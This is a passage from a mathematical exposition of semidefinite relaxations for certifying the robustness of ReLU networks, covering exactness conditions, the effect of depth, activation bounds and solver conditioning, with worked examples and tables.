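This certifies the network up to $\epsilon\approx1.0349$. Solving the dual again for each $\epsilon$ extends the range only to 1.0355, although the network is robust for every $\epsilon<1.25$. In a deep network, a larger input set also widens the activation bounds, so reusing a certificate requires new bounds and a new value of $\gamma$. The certificate does not cover other kinds of changes, such as rotating an image, unless the resulting images belong to the input set.

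The proof also assumes that the network computes with real numbers. A program that runs the network rounds after almost every operation, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds the products. The ReLU equations then hold only approximately, even if the certificate is exact. The certificate still covers the program if $\gamma<-r$, where $r$ is a separate limit on how much rounding can change the margin anywhere in the set. A value of $\gamma$ barely below zero may therefore not be enough.

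### The S-procedure and DeepSDP

Control engineers call this type of argument the S-procedure. To show that one quadratic inequality follows from others, they look for nonnegative multipliers that combine them into a single inequality that holds for all real vectors. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab and colleagues use this argument without introducing a lifted matrix. Their method, DeepSDP, searches for three matrices that satisfy $M_{\text{in}}+M_{\text{mid}}+M_{\text{out}}\preceq0$, which means that the negative of the sum is positive semidefinite. The matrix $M_{\text{in}}$ contains the multipliers of the input limits, $M_{\text{mid}}$ contains those of the ReLU constraints, and $M_{\text{out}}$ encodes the claim that the output satisfies $c^\top f(x)\le d$. Multiplying the sum on both sides by the vector of all activations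 and 1 gives three terms whose total is at most zero. The first two are nonnegative when the activations come from an allowed input, so the third, $2(c^\top f(x)-d)$, cannot be positive. Minimizing $d$ gives the best such bound, so $d$ plays the role of $\gamma$. With the same constraints, the sum of the matrices equals $-2S$ up to the order of its rows and columns. Azuma and colleagues instead derive DeepSDP by writing the network as a QCQP, relaxing it and taking the dual. The full version of DeepSDP also contains constraints that compare pairs of units, which the 2018 relaxation lacks, so its bound can be lower. Without these constraints and with the same activation bounds, DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation give the same bound.

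## When the relaxation is exact and why depth breaks it

Because the margin problem is NP-hard, the Shor relaxation can't be exact for every network unless P = NP. It is exact for some networks and input sets, and most known conditions for exactness apply to networks with a single hidden layer.

### Rank one and collinear Gram vectors

A feasible $P$ of rank one describes an actual run of the network, so if some optimal $P$ has rank one, there is no gap. Conversely, if there is no gap, the rank-one matrix of a worst-case input attains the bound and is therefore optimal. In terms of Gram vectors, $P$ has rank one when every $\vec u$ is a multiple of $e$, or equivalently $\|\vec u\|=|e\cdot\vec u|$.

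Only the input vectors need checking, because Zhang shows that if the vectors entering a ReLU are collinear with $e$, so is the vector leaving it. If the weighted sum entering a unit has the vector $\vec a=ae$, the quadratic constraint becomes $\|\vec z\|^2\le a\,(e\cdot\vec z)$. When $a<0$, the right side is at most zero, since $e\cdot\vec z\ge0$, and so $\vec z=0$. When $a\ge0$, the constraint $e\cdot\vec z\ge a$ gives $\|\vec z\|^2\le(e\cdot\vec z)^2$. No vector is shorter than its coordinate along $e$, so $\vec z$ is a multiple of $e$. The same argument applies at each layer, so the relaxation can have a gap only if some input vector is not collinear with $e$.

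Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if the rank-one matrix is its unique solution, because interior-point methods, the standard solvers for semidefinite programs, converge to an optimal matrix of maximum rank. If two different rank-one matrices are optimal, their average is also optimal and has rank two, so the solver returns neither of them.

For example, let $z_1=\max(x,0)$ with $-1\le x\le1$, and maximize $z_1-\tfrac12x$. This function equals $\tfrac12|x|$, so its maximum is $\tfrac12$, at both ends of the interval. The relaxation satisfies $z_1\le\tfrac12(x+\|\vec x\|)$, so $z_1-\tfrac12x\le\tfrac12\|\vec x\|\le\tfrac12$, and the relaxation is exact. Its optimal matrices form a segment that joins the rank-one matrices for $x=1$ and $x=-1$. By symmetry, an interior-point method ends at the midpoint, where $x=0$ and $z_1=\tfrac12$. But the true value of $z_1$ at $x=0$ is 0, so the solver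 returns the correct bound with an input that does not attain it. A verifier needs only the bound, but Zhang requires uniqueness because he also wants the input that attains it.

### The nearest input that reaches a target

Zhang studies a different question from the margin problem. Given a clean input $\bar x$ and a target output $t$, he seeks the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output $f(x)$ within a radius $\rho$ of the target:

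$$\min_x\ \|x-\bar x\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-t\|_2\le\rho.$$

Because this is a minimization, the relaxation gives a lower bound on the distance. For one neuron, it minimizes $\|\vec x-\bar xe\|$ over Gram vectors $\vec x$ and $\vec z$, subject to $\|\vec z-te\|\le\rho$ and the ReLU constraints, which confine $\vec z$ to a spherical cap. Zhang solves this problem with two projections.

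He first fixes $\vec x$ and projects $te$ onto the cap. If $t>\max(x,0)$, the nearest point lies on the round part, at distance $\|te-\tfrac12\vec x\|-\tfrac12\|\vec x\|$. Otherwise, it lies on the flat part directly above $te$, at distance $\max(x,0)-t$. The distance is always the larger of these two expressions.

It remains to choose the $\vec x$ nearest to $\bar xe$ for which this distance is at most $\rho$. If $t>\rho$, the permitted vectors satisfy $e\cdot\vec x\le t+\rho$ and

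$$\|\vec x-2te\|-\|\vec x\|\le2\rho.$$

The points on the boundary of the last condition have distances from $2te$ and from the origin that differ by $2\rho$, and they form one sheet of a hyperboloid. Its vertex is $(t-\rho)e$, which corresponds to the smallest input that works for the true neuron. The permitted set, which Zhang calls a hyperboloidal cap, lies above this sheet and isn't convex.

A clean input below $t-\rho$ lies inside the sheet. If it is close to the vertex, the vertex is the nearest permitted point, so $\vec x$ is a multiple of $e$ and the relaxation is exact. If its distance to the vertex exceeds the sheet's radius of curvature there, $(t^2-\rho^2)/\rho$, the sides of the sheet are nearer, so the optimal $\vec x$ leans away from $e$.

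Zhang's theorem for one neuron says that the relaxation is tight if and only if

$$\rho\ge|t|\qquad\text{or}\qquad\rho<\frac{t}{1-\min\{0,\bar x/t\}}.$$

For a positive target and a clean input $\bar x\ge0$, one of these conditions always holds, so a gap requires a clean input on the flat side of the ReLU. With $t=1$ and $\bar x=-1$, the relaxation falls in the theorem's loose case for $0.5\le\rho<1$. In this range the true neuron's input must rise to $1-\rho$, a distance of $2-\rho$, while the relaxation's bound is $\sqrt{3(1-\rho^2)}$. Both equal 1.5 at $\rho=0.5$, so the gap opens only above that radius.

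At $\rho=0.8$, the true distance is 1.2 and the bound is about 1.04. The optimal vectors are approximately $\vec x=(-0.28,0.75)$ and $\vec z=(0.24,0.25)$. The relaxed neuron outputs 0.24 even though its input is negative, because the perpendicular part of $\vec x$ makes $\vec x$ longer and the cap larger. At $\rho=1$ the clean input becomes acceptable, so the true distance jumps from 1 to 0. The relaxation's bound falls to 0 gradually, so just below $\rho=1$ it is close to 0 and almost uninformative. A more negative clean input widens the range of $\rho$ over which there is a gap. For $\bar x=-9$, that range runs from 0.1 to 1.

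### One hidden layer

For a whole layer, $f(x)=\max(Wx,0)$, the relaxation has to project several points onto the intersection of several hyperboloidal caps. Zhang finds conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. The relaxation is tight if the clean input already meets the target, which makes the optimal distance zero, or if

$$\rho<\frac{t_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\|W\bar x-t\|_\infty<\frac{t_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad\kappa=\|W\|_2^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty.$$

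Here $t_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target, $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ of a vector is its largest absolute entry, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. The conditions require the target to be positive for every unit, the radius to be small, and the clean input to be not too far from the target. The number $\kappa$ is at least 1 and grows as the rows of $W$ become closer to linearly dependent. For one neuron with $t=1$ and $\bar x=-1$, the conditions guarantee exactness only for $\rho<0.25$, although the relaxation is exact for $\rho$ up to 0.5.

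The small network $z_1=\max(x_1+x_2,0)$, $z_2=\max(x_1-x_2,0)$ has $\kappa=1$. Take the clean input $(0,0)$ and the target $(1,1)$. The ReLU equations imply that each $\vec z_i$ is no longer than the vector of its weighted sum, so the parallelogram law gives

$$\|\vec x_1\|^2+\|\vec x_2\|^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(\|\vec z_1\|^2+\|\vec z_2\|^2\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12(\sqrt2-\rho)^2.$$

The last step holds because the outputs lie within $\rho$ of the target, which has length $\sqrt2$. The relaxed distance is therefore at least $1-\rho/\sqrt2$. The true network attains this value at $x=(1-\rho/\sqrt2,\,0)$, so the relaxation is exact for every $\rho$ up to $\sqrt2$.

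For the same network and clean input, maximizing $z_1+z_2$ over the box left a gap because components perpendicular to $e$ affect the two problems differently. Zhang's objective contains the squared length of $\vec x_j-\bar x_je$, so a perpendicular component is penalized as much as a change in the input of the same size. In the margin problem, the box bounds each coordinate separately, so $\vec x_2$ can have a perpendicular component without penalty.

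Zhang's problem also requires more than a misclassification, because the output must land in a ball inside the half-space where the wrong class scores at least as high as the true one. The ball approaches this half-space as its radius $\rho$ goes to infinity and its centre moves away, but it is smaller at any finite $\rho$. The distance from the original input to the nearest input whose output lands in the ball is therefore at least the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so an exact solution provides an attack but does not certify robustness.

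Zhang tried this on a network with one layer of 50 units that classifies images of handwritten digits, reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. The relaxed distance matched the actual distance of the returned input for $\rho$ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for $\rho$ of at least 60. Between those ranges, the relaxation was loose and the returned input missed the ball around the target, but the network still always misclassified that input.

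### Maximizing over balls and boxes

Azuma and colleagues maximize a linear function of the outputs of one hidden layer over a fixed input set, which is the problem that certification requires. Unlike Zhang, they count the relaxation as tight if any optimal matrix has rank one. For a single neuron whose weighted sum ranges from $l$ to $u$, they prove that the relaxation is exact if the midpoint of this interval is at least 0, that is, $l\ge-u$. This condition isn't necessary, since the relaxation is exact down to $l=-3u$ when the objective is to maximize a single neuron's output.

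For a layer with a box of inputs and a diagonal weight matrix, Azuma and colleagues show that the relaxation is exact if it is exact for every unit, since each unit has its own input. Units in a useful classifier share inputs, which can create a gap. The small network has such a gap even though the relaxation would be exact for each unit alone, because both weighted sums have midpoint 0.

Their third result is a theorem that, for inputs in an $\ell_2$ ball, the relaxation for one hidden layer has a rank-one solution whatever the weights. The small network is consistent with this. Over a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, the true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ is $2r$, at $(r,0)$, and the relaxation gives the same value. Its bound for the box was the sum of $e\cdot\vec x_1$ and half the total length of the parallelogram's diagonals. The disc limits $\|\vec x_1\|^2+\|\vec x_2\|^2$ to $r^2$, so neither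 part can exceed $r$. When $\vec x_1=re$, this limit forces $\vec x_2=0$.

As stated, however, the theorem is false. A counterexample is a network of six units without biases, with weights $w_k$ and $-w_k$, where $w_k=(\cos60k^\circ,\sin60k^\circ)$ for $k=0,1,2$. The outputs of each pair sum to $|w_k^\top x|$. Over the unit disc, the sum of all six outputs has a maximum of 2, attained at $x=(1,0)$, where the pairs contribute $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12$.

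In the relaxation, a pair can contribute the length of its weighted sum, $\|\cos(60k^\circ)\,\vec x_1+\sin(60k^\circ)\,\vec x_2\|$. If $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ are perpendicular and each have length $1/\sqrt2$, they satisfy the disc constraint and this length is $1/\sqrt2$ for every pair. The three pairs then total $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$. This exceeds the true maximum, so no optimal matrix can have rank one. If the true class always scored 2.05, the network would be robust on the disc, with a largest margin of $-0.05$, but the relaxation would not certify it because its bound on the margin would be positive, about 0.07.

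The error lies in the step from output vectors to input vectors. Azuma and colleagues write the optimal input vectors as combinations of $e$ and the output vectors, with coefficients that depend on the output vectors. They then replace every output vector by its component along $e$ but keep the coefficients fixed. In the counterexample, we can choose $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ perpendicular to $e$, with each of the six outputs having coordinate 0.354 along $e$. After the replacement, both units of a pair would need a weighted sum of at least 0.354, which is impossible because their sums are negatives of each other. Exactness over an $\ell_2$ ball therefore depends on the weights, even with one layer.

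### A test based on local linearity

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (2020), maximize the margin over a box and start from a candidate attack. Let $x^\star$ be a local maximum of the margin, and suppose that no unit's weighted sum is zero there. The network is then linear near $x^\star$, with some gradient $g$. Let $s_i=|(Wx^\star+b)_i|$, which measures how far unit $i$ is from switching. Dvijotham and colleagues call these numbers margins of linearity. For one hidden layer with output weights $c$ and a box of half-widths $\epsilon_j$, their condition is

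$$\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{|g|}{\epsilon}\Big)-W^\top\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{\max(c,0)}{2s}\Big)W\succeq0,$$

with all divisions entry by entry. If it holds, $x^\star$ is a global maximum and the relaxation is exact.

The proof constructs a dual certificate with multipliers $\lambda_i=\max(c_i,0)/s_i$ for the ReLU equations and $\eta_j=|g_j|/(2\epsilon_j)$ for the input limits. For negative output weights, it uses the linear ReLU constraints instead. With these choices, the derivatives of the Lagrangian vanish at $x^\star$ and its activations, and the Lagrangian's value there is the network's actual margin. The displayed condition makes the Lagrangian concave, so this value is its maximum over all real vectors, and the certificate proves a bound equal to the margin at $x^\star$.

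The condition is easier to satisfy when gradients are large and units are far from switching, and harder when the box or the positive output weights are larger. If no output weight is positive, the subtracted matrix is zero and the condition always holds. The margin is then a concave function of the input, so every local maximum is global.

For one neuron with input between $l$ and $u$, where $u>0$, the maximum is at $x^\star=u$, with $g=1$, $s=u$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac12(u-l)$. The condition becomes $1/\epsilon\ge1/(2u)$, which simplifies to $l\ge-3u$. A gap appears whenever $l<-3u$, so for one neuron the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

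For the small network on the box, the gradient at $(1,0)$ is $(2,0)$ and both margins of linearity are 1. The matrix in the condition is diagonal with entries $2-1=1$ and $0-1=-1$, so the test fails, as it must when the relaxation has a gap. The failure comes from the coordinate $x_2$, which has no effect on the margin near the worst input. In a larger network, a single such coordinate makes the test fail if it feeds a unit with a positive output weight.

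Dvijotham and colleagues expect their condition to suit robust networks, because training on attacked inputs (adversarial training) tends to make a network locally linear. This makes the condition plausible but doesn't prove that it holds for a given image, where the gradients, margins and weights must together satisfy the matrix inequality.

### How a second layer uses the perpendicular component

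Return to $z_1=\max(x,0)$ with $-1\le x\le1$, and add a second layer, $z_2=\max(z_1,0)$. Since $z_1$ is never negative, $z_2=z_1$, and the largest value of $z_2-\tfrac12x$ is still $\tfrac12$. The relaxation was exact for $z_1-\tfrac12x$. For $z_2-\tfrac12x$, with no limits on $z_1$, it gives $\tfrac{\sqrt2}2\approx0.707$. With $e=(1,0)$, it attains this value at

$$\vec x=(-0.707,\,0.707),\qquad\vec z_1=(0,\,0.707),\qquad\vec z_2=(0.354,\,0.354).$$

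These vectors satisfy the constraints, since $\|\vec x\|^2=1$, $\|\vec z_1\|^2=\vec x\cdot\vec z_1=0.5$ and $\|\vec z_2\|^2=\vec z_1\cdot\vec z_2=0.25$. The linear constraints hold too, because the coordinates along $e$ are $-0.707$, 0 and 0.354.

The vector $\vec z_1$ is perpendicular to $e$, so its coordinate along $e$ is zero and it contributes nothing to an objective that contains $z_1$. But the second ReLU takes the whole vector as input, and the vector's perpendicular length allows an output as large as $\tfrac12(e\cdot\vec z_1+\|\vec z_1\|)\approx0.354$.

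The probabilistic interpretation shows what goes wrong. A vector with coordinates $(p,q)$ stands for a number that equals $p+q$ or $p-q$ with equal probability:

| | $x$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | $0$ | $0.707$ | $0.707$ |
| Other case | $-1.414$ | $-0.707$ | $0$ |
| Average | $-0.707$ | $0$ | $0.354$ |

The relaxation enforces $z_1\ge0$ only on average, so one of the two values of $z_1$ is negative, which can't happen in the network. The second ReLU treats both values correctly, but because it replaces the negative one with zero, its average output is positive.

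No other choice of vectors does better. If $\vec z_1$ makes an angle $\theta$ with $e$, the best $\vec x$ gives the value $\tfrac12\sqrt{2-\cos^2\theta}$. This value rises from $\tfrac12$, when $\vec z_1$ is a multiple of $e$, to 0.707 at 90 degrees, and the constraint $z_1\ge0$ rules out larger angles. Limits on $z_1$ would restrict the component of $\vec z_1$ perpendicular to $e$.

Further layers make the bound worse, even though they leave the function unchanged. A ReLU can turn its input vector by an angle $\alpha$ at the price of shortening it by the factor $\cos\alpha$, and many small turns towards $e$ lose less length than a few large ones. With $n$ layers and no limits on hidden units, the bound is $\sqrt{\cos^{2n}(90^\circ/n)+\tfrac14}$:

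| Layers | True maximum | Shor bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.015 |

As the number of layers grows, the bound approaches $\tfrac{\sqrt5}2\approx1.118$.

Zhang explains the effect of depth using the same two-layer function in his target problem. With one layer, $\vec z_1$ must lie in a ball around $te$. A second layer puts this constraint on $\vec z_2$ instead, so $\vec z_1$ only has to lie in the hyperboloidal cap. If the clean input $\bar x$ is negative and $\vec z_1$ is at an angle $\theta$ to $e$, the nearest suitable $\vec x$ is $\|\vec z_1\|+|\bar x|\cos\theta$ away. Tilting $\vec z_1$ lowers the cosine but requires a longer vector. This length grows less than half as fast on the hyperboloid as on the ball, so tilting starts to reduce the distance at a much smaller $|\bar x|$.

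For $t=1$, the one-layer relaxation is exact up to $\rho=1/(1+|\bar x|)$. The two-layer relaxation is exact only up to $\rho=(1-|\bar x|)/(1+|\bar x|)$, which is zero when $\bar x=-1$. In that case there is a gap at every radius below 1:

| $\rho$ | True distance | Bound, one layer | Bound, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.890 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.686 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.232 |
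| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.039 | 0.450 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 | 0.211 |

For deep networks in general, Zhang proves exactness only in the trivial case where the clean input already meets the target.

### Exactness in trained networks

Zhang tested the effect of depth on two networks that classify handwritten digits. One has three fully connected layers of 50 units and takes images of 7 by 7 pixels. The other has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, and takes the original 28 by 28 pixel images. He cut each network off after one or more layers and solved 1,000 instances of the target problem for each depth and radius. Each instance used a new held-out image as the clean input and the network's output for the previous image as the target, so at least one input was guaranteed to produce the target. He counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000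 times its second largest.

The convolutional network's success rate was 100% over one layer and 0% over two or more. In the one-layer problems, failures were most likely at intermediate radii, as the theorems suggest. Zhang also found somewhat lower success rates on the convolutional network at very small and very large radii, which he attributes partly to numerical difficulties.

The local search's successes are stronger evidence than its failures. Zhang used this search because the convolutional network was too large for an interior-point method. It gives each activation one coordinate along $e$ and one perpendicular to it. If the search ends at a point that satisfies the optimality conditions and has no perpendicular components, a known result guarantees that the point is globally optimal. If it ends elsewhere, the relaxation may be loose or the search may have got stuck. Zhang reports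 that the search succeeded whenever the relaxation was tight, but he has no proof that it must. For the fully connected network he used an interior-point solver, which doesn't get stuck in this way, and he again found the relaxation generally loose over several layers.

The relaxation is exact in one-layer cases that his theorem does not cover. The theorem's nontrivial condition requires $WW^\top$ to be invertible, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as units. The first layer of the fully connected network has 50 units and 49 input pixels, and that of the convolutional network has at least 2,704 units and 784 input pixels. Why the relaxation is exact so often for these layers remains unexplained.

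For margins over a box, Dvijotham and colleagues extend their test to any number of layers. Each hidden layer's multipliers now have to make the Lagrangian concave together with the layer before and the layer after, so the test divides them into a share $\theta_k$ for one and $1-\theta_k$ for the other. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the activations of layer $k$, let $s_k$ hold the margins of linearity of that layer, and let $W_{k-1}$ be the weights leading into it. With $\lambda_k=\max(g_k,\kappa_k)/s_k$ for freely chosen numbers $\kappa_k\ge0$, the conditions are

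$$\operatorname{diag}(\lambda_{k-1})-W_{k-1}^\top\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{\lambda_k}{4\theta_k(1-\theta_{k-1})}\Big)W_{k-1}\succeq0\quad\text{for } k\ge2,$$

$$\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{|g_0|}{\epsilon}\Big)-W_0^\top\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{\lambda_1}{2\theta_1}\Big)W_0\succeq0.$$

The last hidden layer has no successor, so its share is 1.

A chain of $n$ ReLUs shows what this division costs. Let the input range from $l$ to $u$, with $u>0$, and maximize the final output. The best shares satisfy the conditions when

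$$l\ge-\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)u.$$

The relaxation is exact for $l$ as low as $-3u$ with one layer, $-2u$ with two layers, and only slightly below $-u$ with many layers. Without limits on the hidden units, these thresholds are sharp, because for any lower $l$, tilting the input vector slightly away from $e$ raises the relaxed output above $u$.

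## Bounds on hidden activations

Depth loosens the relaxation because the Gram vector of a hidden unit can lean away from $e$ and pass its extra length on to the next layer. Activation bounds restrict this lean. If a hidden unit's output $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every input in the attacker's set, the verifier can add the same kind of constraint that describes the input box:

$$(z-l)(z-u)\le0,\qquad\text{lifted to}\qquad P[z^2]\le(l+u)\,P[z]-lu.$$

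In the exact problem this constraint is redundant, since every run of the network satisfies it. Its effect on the relaxation becomes visible if we split $\vec z$ into its coordinate $p=e\cdot\vec z$ and a perpendicular component of length $q$. Then $P[z^2]=p^2+q^2$, and the constraint becomes

$$q^2\le(p-l)(u-p).$$

As with the inputs, the perpendicular component is never longer than $\tfrac12(u-l)$. For example, its length is at most 0.5 when $l=0$ and $u=1$, and at most 0.1 when $l=0.4$ and $u=0.6$.

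A unit that receives the vector $\vec a$ can output up to $\tfrac12(e\cdot\vec a+\|\vec a\|)$, so shorter vectors in one layer reduce the overstatement in the next. Raghunathan and colleagues add bounds on the hidden activations for this reason. They note that the optimum is finite even without these bounds, because the input bounds already limit the length of every later vector, though less tightly.

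### From 0.707 to 5/8

We return to the example $z_1=\max(x,0)$ and $z_2=\max(z_1,0)$ with $-1\le x\le1$, and maximize $z_2-\tfrac12x$. The true maximum is $\tfrac12$, but the relaxation without bounds on the hidden activations gives $\tfrac{\sqrt2}2\approx0.707$. Since $x$ never exceeds 1, we can add the bound $0\le z_1\le1$, which becomes $\|\vec z_1\|^2\le e\cdot\vec z_1$ in the relaxation.

Let $r=\|\vec z_1\|$ and $p=e\cdot\vec z_1$. The second ReLU outputs at most $\tfrac12(p+r)$, so

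$$z_2-\tfrac12x\le\tfrac12\big[r+e\cdot(\vec z_1-\vec x)\big].$$

By the first ReLU equation, $\vec z_1-\vec x$ is perpendicular to $\vec z_1$, and its squared length is $\|\vec x\|^2-r^2\le1-r^2$. Only the part of $e$ perpendicular to $\vec z_1$ contributes to the inner product, and that part has length $\sqrt{1-p^2/r^2}$. Therefore

$$z_2-\tfrac12x\le\tfrac12\Big[r+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{1-p^2/r^2}\Big].$$

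The hidden limit gives $p\ge r^2$, so the second root is no larger than the first and

$$z_2-\tfrac12x\le\tfrac12(r+1-r^2)=\tfrac58-\tfrac12\big(r-\tfrac12\big)^2\le\tfrac58.$$

(If $r=0$, both outputs are zero and the value is at most $\tfrac12$.) The relaxation attains $\tfrac58$ at

$$\vec x=(-0.5,\,0.866),\qquad\vec z_1=(0.25,\,0.433),\qquad\vec z_2=(0.375,\,0.217).$$

In the probabilistic reading, $z_1$ now equals 0.683 or $-0.183$ with equal probability. Without the limit, it was 0.707 or $-0.707$. The relaxation still allows a negative output, but one much closer to zero.

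A looser limit helps less. The valid but careless bound $0\le z_1\le2$ gives about 0.685.

Limits also slow the growth of the bound with depth. Suppose that every hidden unit in a chain of $n$ ReLUs has limits 0 and 1. If $\vec z_1$ is at an angle $\theta$ to $e$, its length is at most $\cos\theta$, and the later layers can turn it towards $e$ in equal steps. The bound is then the maximum of $\cos\theta\cos^n(\theta/n)-\tfrac12\cos2\theta$ over $\theta$:

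| Layers | True maximum | Without hidden limits | With hidden limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.665 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.884 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.015 | 0.723 |

With limits, the bound approaches 0.75 instead of 1.118 as the number of layers grows. The improvement comes entirely from the limit on $z_1$, because the later vectors satisfy their limits automatically.

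### Computing the limits

Interval arithmetic computes the limits layer by layer. Let $[W]_+$ keep the positive entries of a matrix and $[W]_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The weighted sums that enter layer $i$ lie between

$$\hat l^i=[W^{i-1}]_+l^{i-1}+[W^{i-1}]_-u^{i-1}+b^{i-1}\quad\text{and}\quad\hat u^i=[W^{i-1}]_+u^{i-1}+[W^{i-1}]_-l^{i-1}+b^{i-1},$$

and the outputs of that layer lie between

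$$l^i=\max(\hat l^i,0)\quad\text{and}\quad u^i=\max(\hat u^i,0).$$

The bounds before the ReLU, $\hat l^i$ and $\hat u^i$, define the triangle relaxation. The bounds after it, $l^i$ and $u^i$, are used in the quadratic constraint on $z$ and in the next step of the recursion.

Some papers do not distinguish bounds on the weighted sums from bounds on the outputs. Raghunathan and colleagues print the recursion without the second step. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) defines its limits as bounds on the weighted sums but applies them to the outputs. For a unit whose sum ranges from $-3$ to $-1$, these limits would require $z\le-1$, which contradicts $z\ge0$. No matrix would then be feasible, and a verifier that treats the maximum over an empty set as $-\infty$ would certify anything. For a sum that can have either sign, the limits are valid but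 weak. In the two-layer example, $-1\le z_1\le1$ requires only $\|\vec z_1\|\le1$, and the bound stays at 0.707.

Interval arithmetic also ignores dependencies between units that share inputs. In the small network with $z_1=\max(x_1+x_2,0)$ and $z_2=\max(x_1-x_2,0)$, both outputs range from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic bounds a later sum $z_1+z_2$ by 4, although the true maximum is 2. Methods that propagate linear bounds give tighter results. They bound each output by a linear function of its weighted sum and substitute backwards until only the inputs remain. Here they give an upper bound of 3, the same as the triangle relaxation.

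α-CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. For a lower limit, it replaces a unit that can switch by $z\ge\alpha a$, which holds for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and it adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the final limit. In the example, slopes of 1 prove only $z_1+z_2\ge2x_1\ge-2$, while slopes of 0 prove the exact lower limit of 0. Raghunathan and colleagues found interval arithmetic good enough for their certificates, but expected that tighter limits could improve them.

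Limits also identify units that never switch. If $\hat u\le0$, the output is always zero and the verifier can delete the unit. If $\hat l\ge0$, the output always equals the weighted sum, and substituting this sum removes the unit and its relaxation gap. Boyer and colleagues prune both kinds. Substitution creates a problem in their method because it uses a separate matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. The next layer's ReLU equations now contain products with units two layers back, which none of the matrices contain. To compensate, they add constraints that bound the later unit in terms of earlier layers.

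### One inactive unit and strict feasibility

Adding a valid constraint cannot loosen the bound, but it may make the program harder to solve. Interior-point methods work with positive definite matrices, so they rely on Slater's condition, which here requires a feasible positive definite $P$. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi et al., 2025) studies how this condition fails.

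A single unit with an upper limit of zero is enough to violate it. If $u=0$ and $l\le0$, the constraint on the unit becomes

$$P[z^2]\le l\,P[z]\le0,$$

because $P[z]\ge0$. A positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entries, so $P[z^2]=0$. But a positive definite matrix has only positive diagonal entries, so no feasible $P$ is positive definite, however large the rest of the network.

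Ueda and colleagues delete every unit for which α-CROWN finds an upper limit of zero. They note that this misses some inactive units, since finding all of them is about as hard as the original verification problem. They regard the missed units as a cause of failure, but the argument above does not cover these units because they enter the program with positive upper limits. A small positive limit can still cause problems, because with $l=0$ the constraint implies $\|\vec z\|\le u$. If $u=10^{-4}$, a diagonal entry is at most $10^{-8}$, and so is the smallest eigenvalue.

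Without bounds on the hidden activations, a positive definite $P$ always exists if $\epsilon>0$ and every unit has a nonzero incoming weight. We can construct one by first giving each input vector its own small component perpendicular to $e$. The vector $\vec a$ entering a unit is then not a multiple of $e$, so the top of the unit's sphere has a coordinate strictly above $\max(e\cdot\vec a,0)$. We choose a point just inside the sphere near the top and move it back onto the sphere in a new direction, perpendicular to all the vectors so far, which gives a vector that satisfies the ReLU constraints. Repeating this for every unit gives linearly independent vectors, whose matrix of inner products is positive definite. Depth alone therefore never prevents strict feasibility in exact arithmetic, but it can make the smallest eigenvalue too small for a solver to distinguish from zero.

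Ueda and colleagues prove an upper bound on this eigenvalue. Let $\widetilde W_i=(b^i\ \ W^i)$ contain the biases and weights leading out of layer $i$, let $\widetilde w_{ij}$ be its $j$th row, and define

$$T_0=\big(\|\bar x\|_2+\epsilon\sqrt{n_0}\big)^2,\qquad T_{i+1}=(1+T_i)\,\|\widetilde W_i\|_F^2,$$

where $n_0$ is the number of inputs and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Every feasible $P$ then satisfies

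$$\lambda_{\min}(P)\le\min_{i,j}\,(1+T_i)\,\|\widetilde w_{ij}\|_2^2.$$

The proof bounds the lengths of the Gram vectors. The ReLU equation implies $\|\vec z\|\le\|\vec a\|$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\|\vec a\|^2\le\|\widetilde w_{ij}\|_2^2(1+S)$, where $S$ is the total squared length of the previous layer's vectors and is bounded by $T_i$. The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are the squared lengths of these vectors, so they are bounded too, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed any of them.

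The theorem shows that one unit with tiny incoming weights and bias is enough to make the program ill-conditioned, but it explains less about the effect of depth. The bound is at least the smallest squared row length, because $1+T_i\ge1$. It could therefore guarantee an eigenvalue as small as $3.5\times10^{-9}$, the average measured at eight layers, only if some row were shorter than about $6\times10^{-5}$.

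### What happens at ten layers

To measure strict feasibility, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest $\lambda$ for which some feasible $P$ has no eigenvalue below $\lambda$. Their networks have 2 to 16 hidden layers of 20 units and classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), reduced to 5 by 5 pixels. For each depth and dataset, they tested ten images on five networks, using a solver with 512-bit arithmetic.

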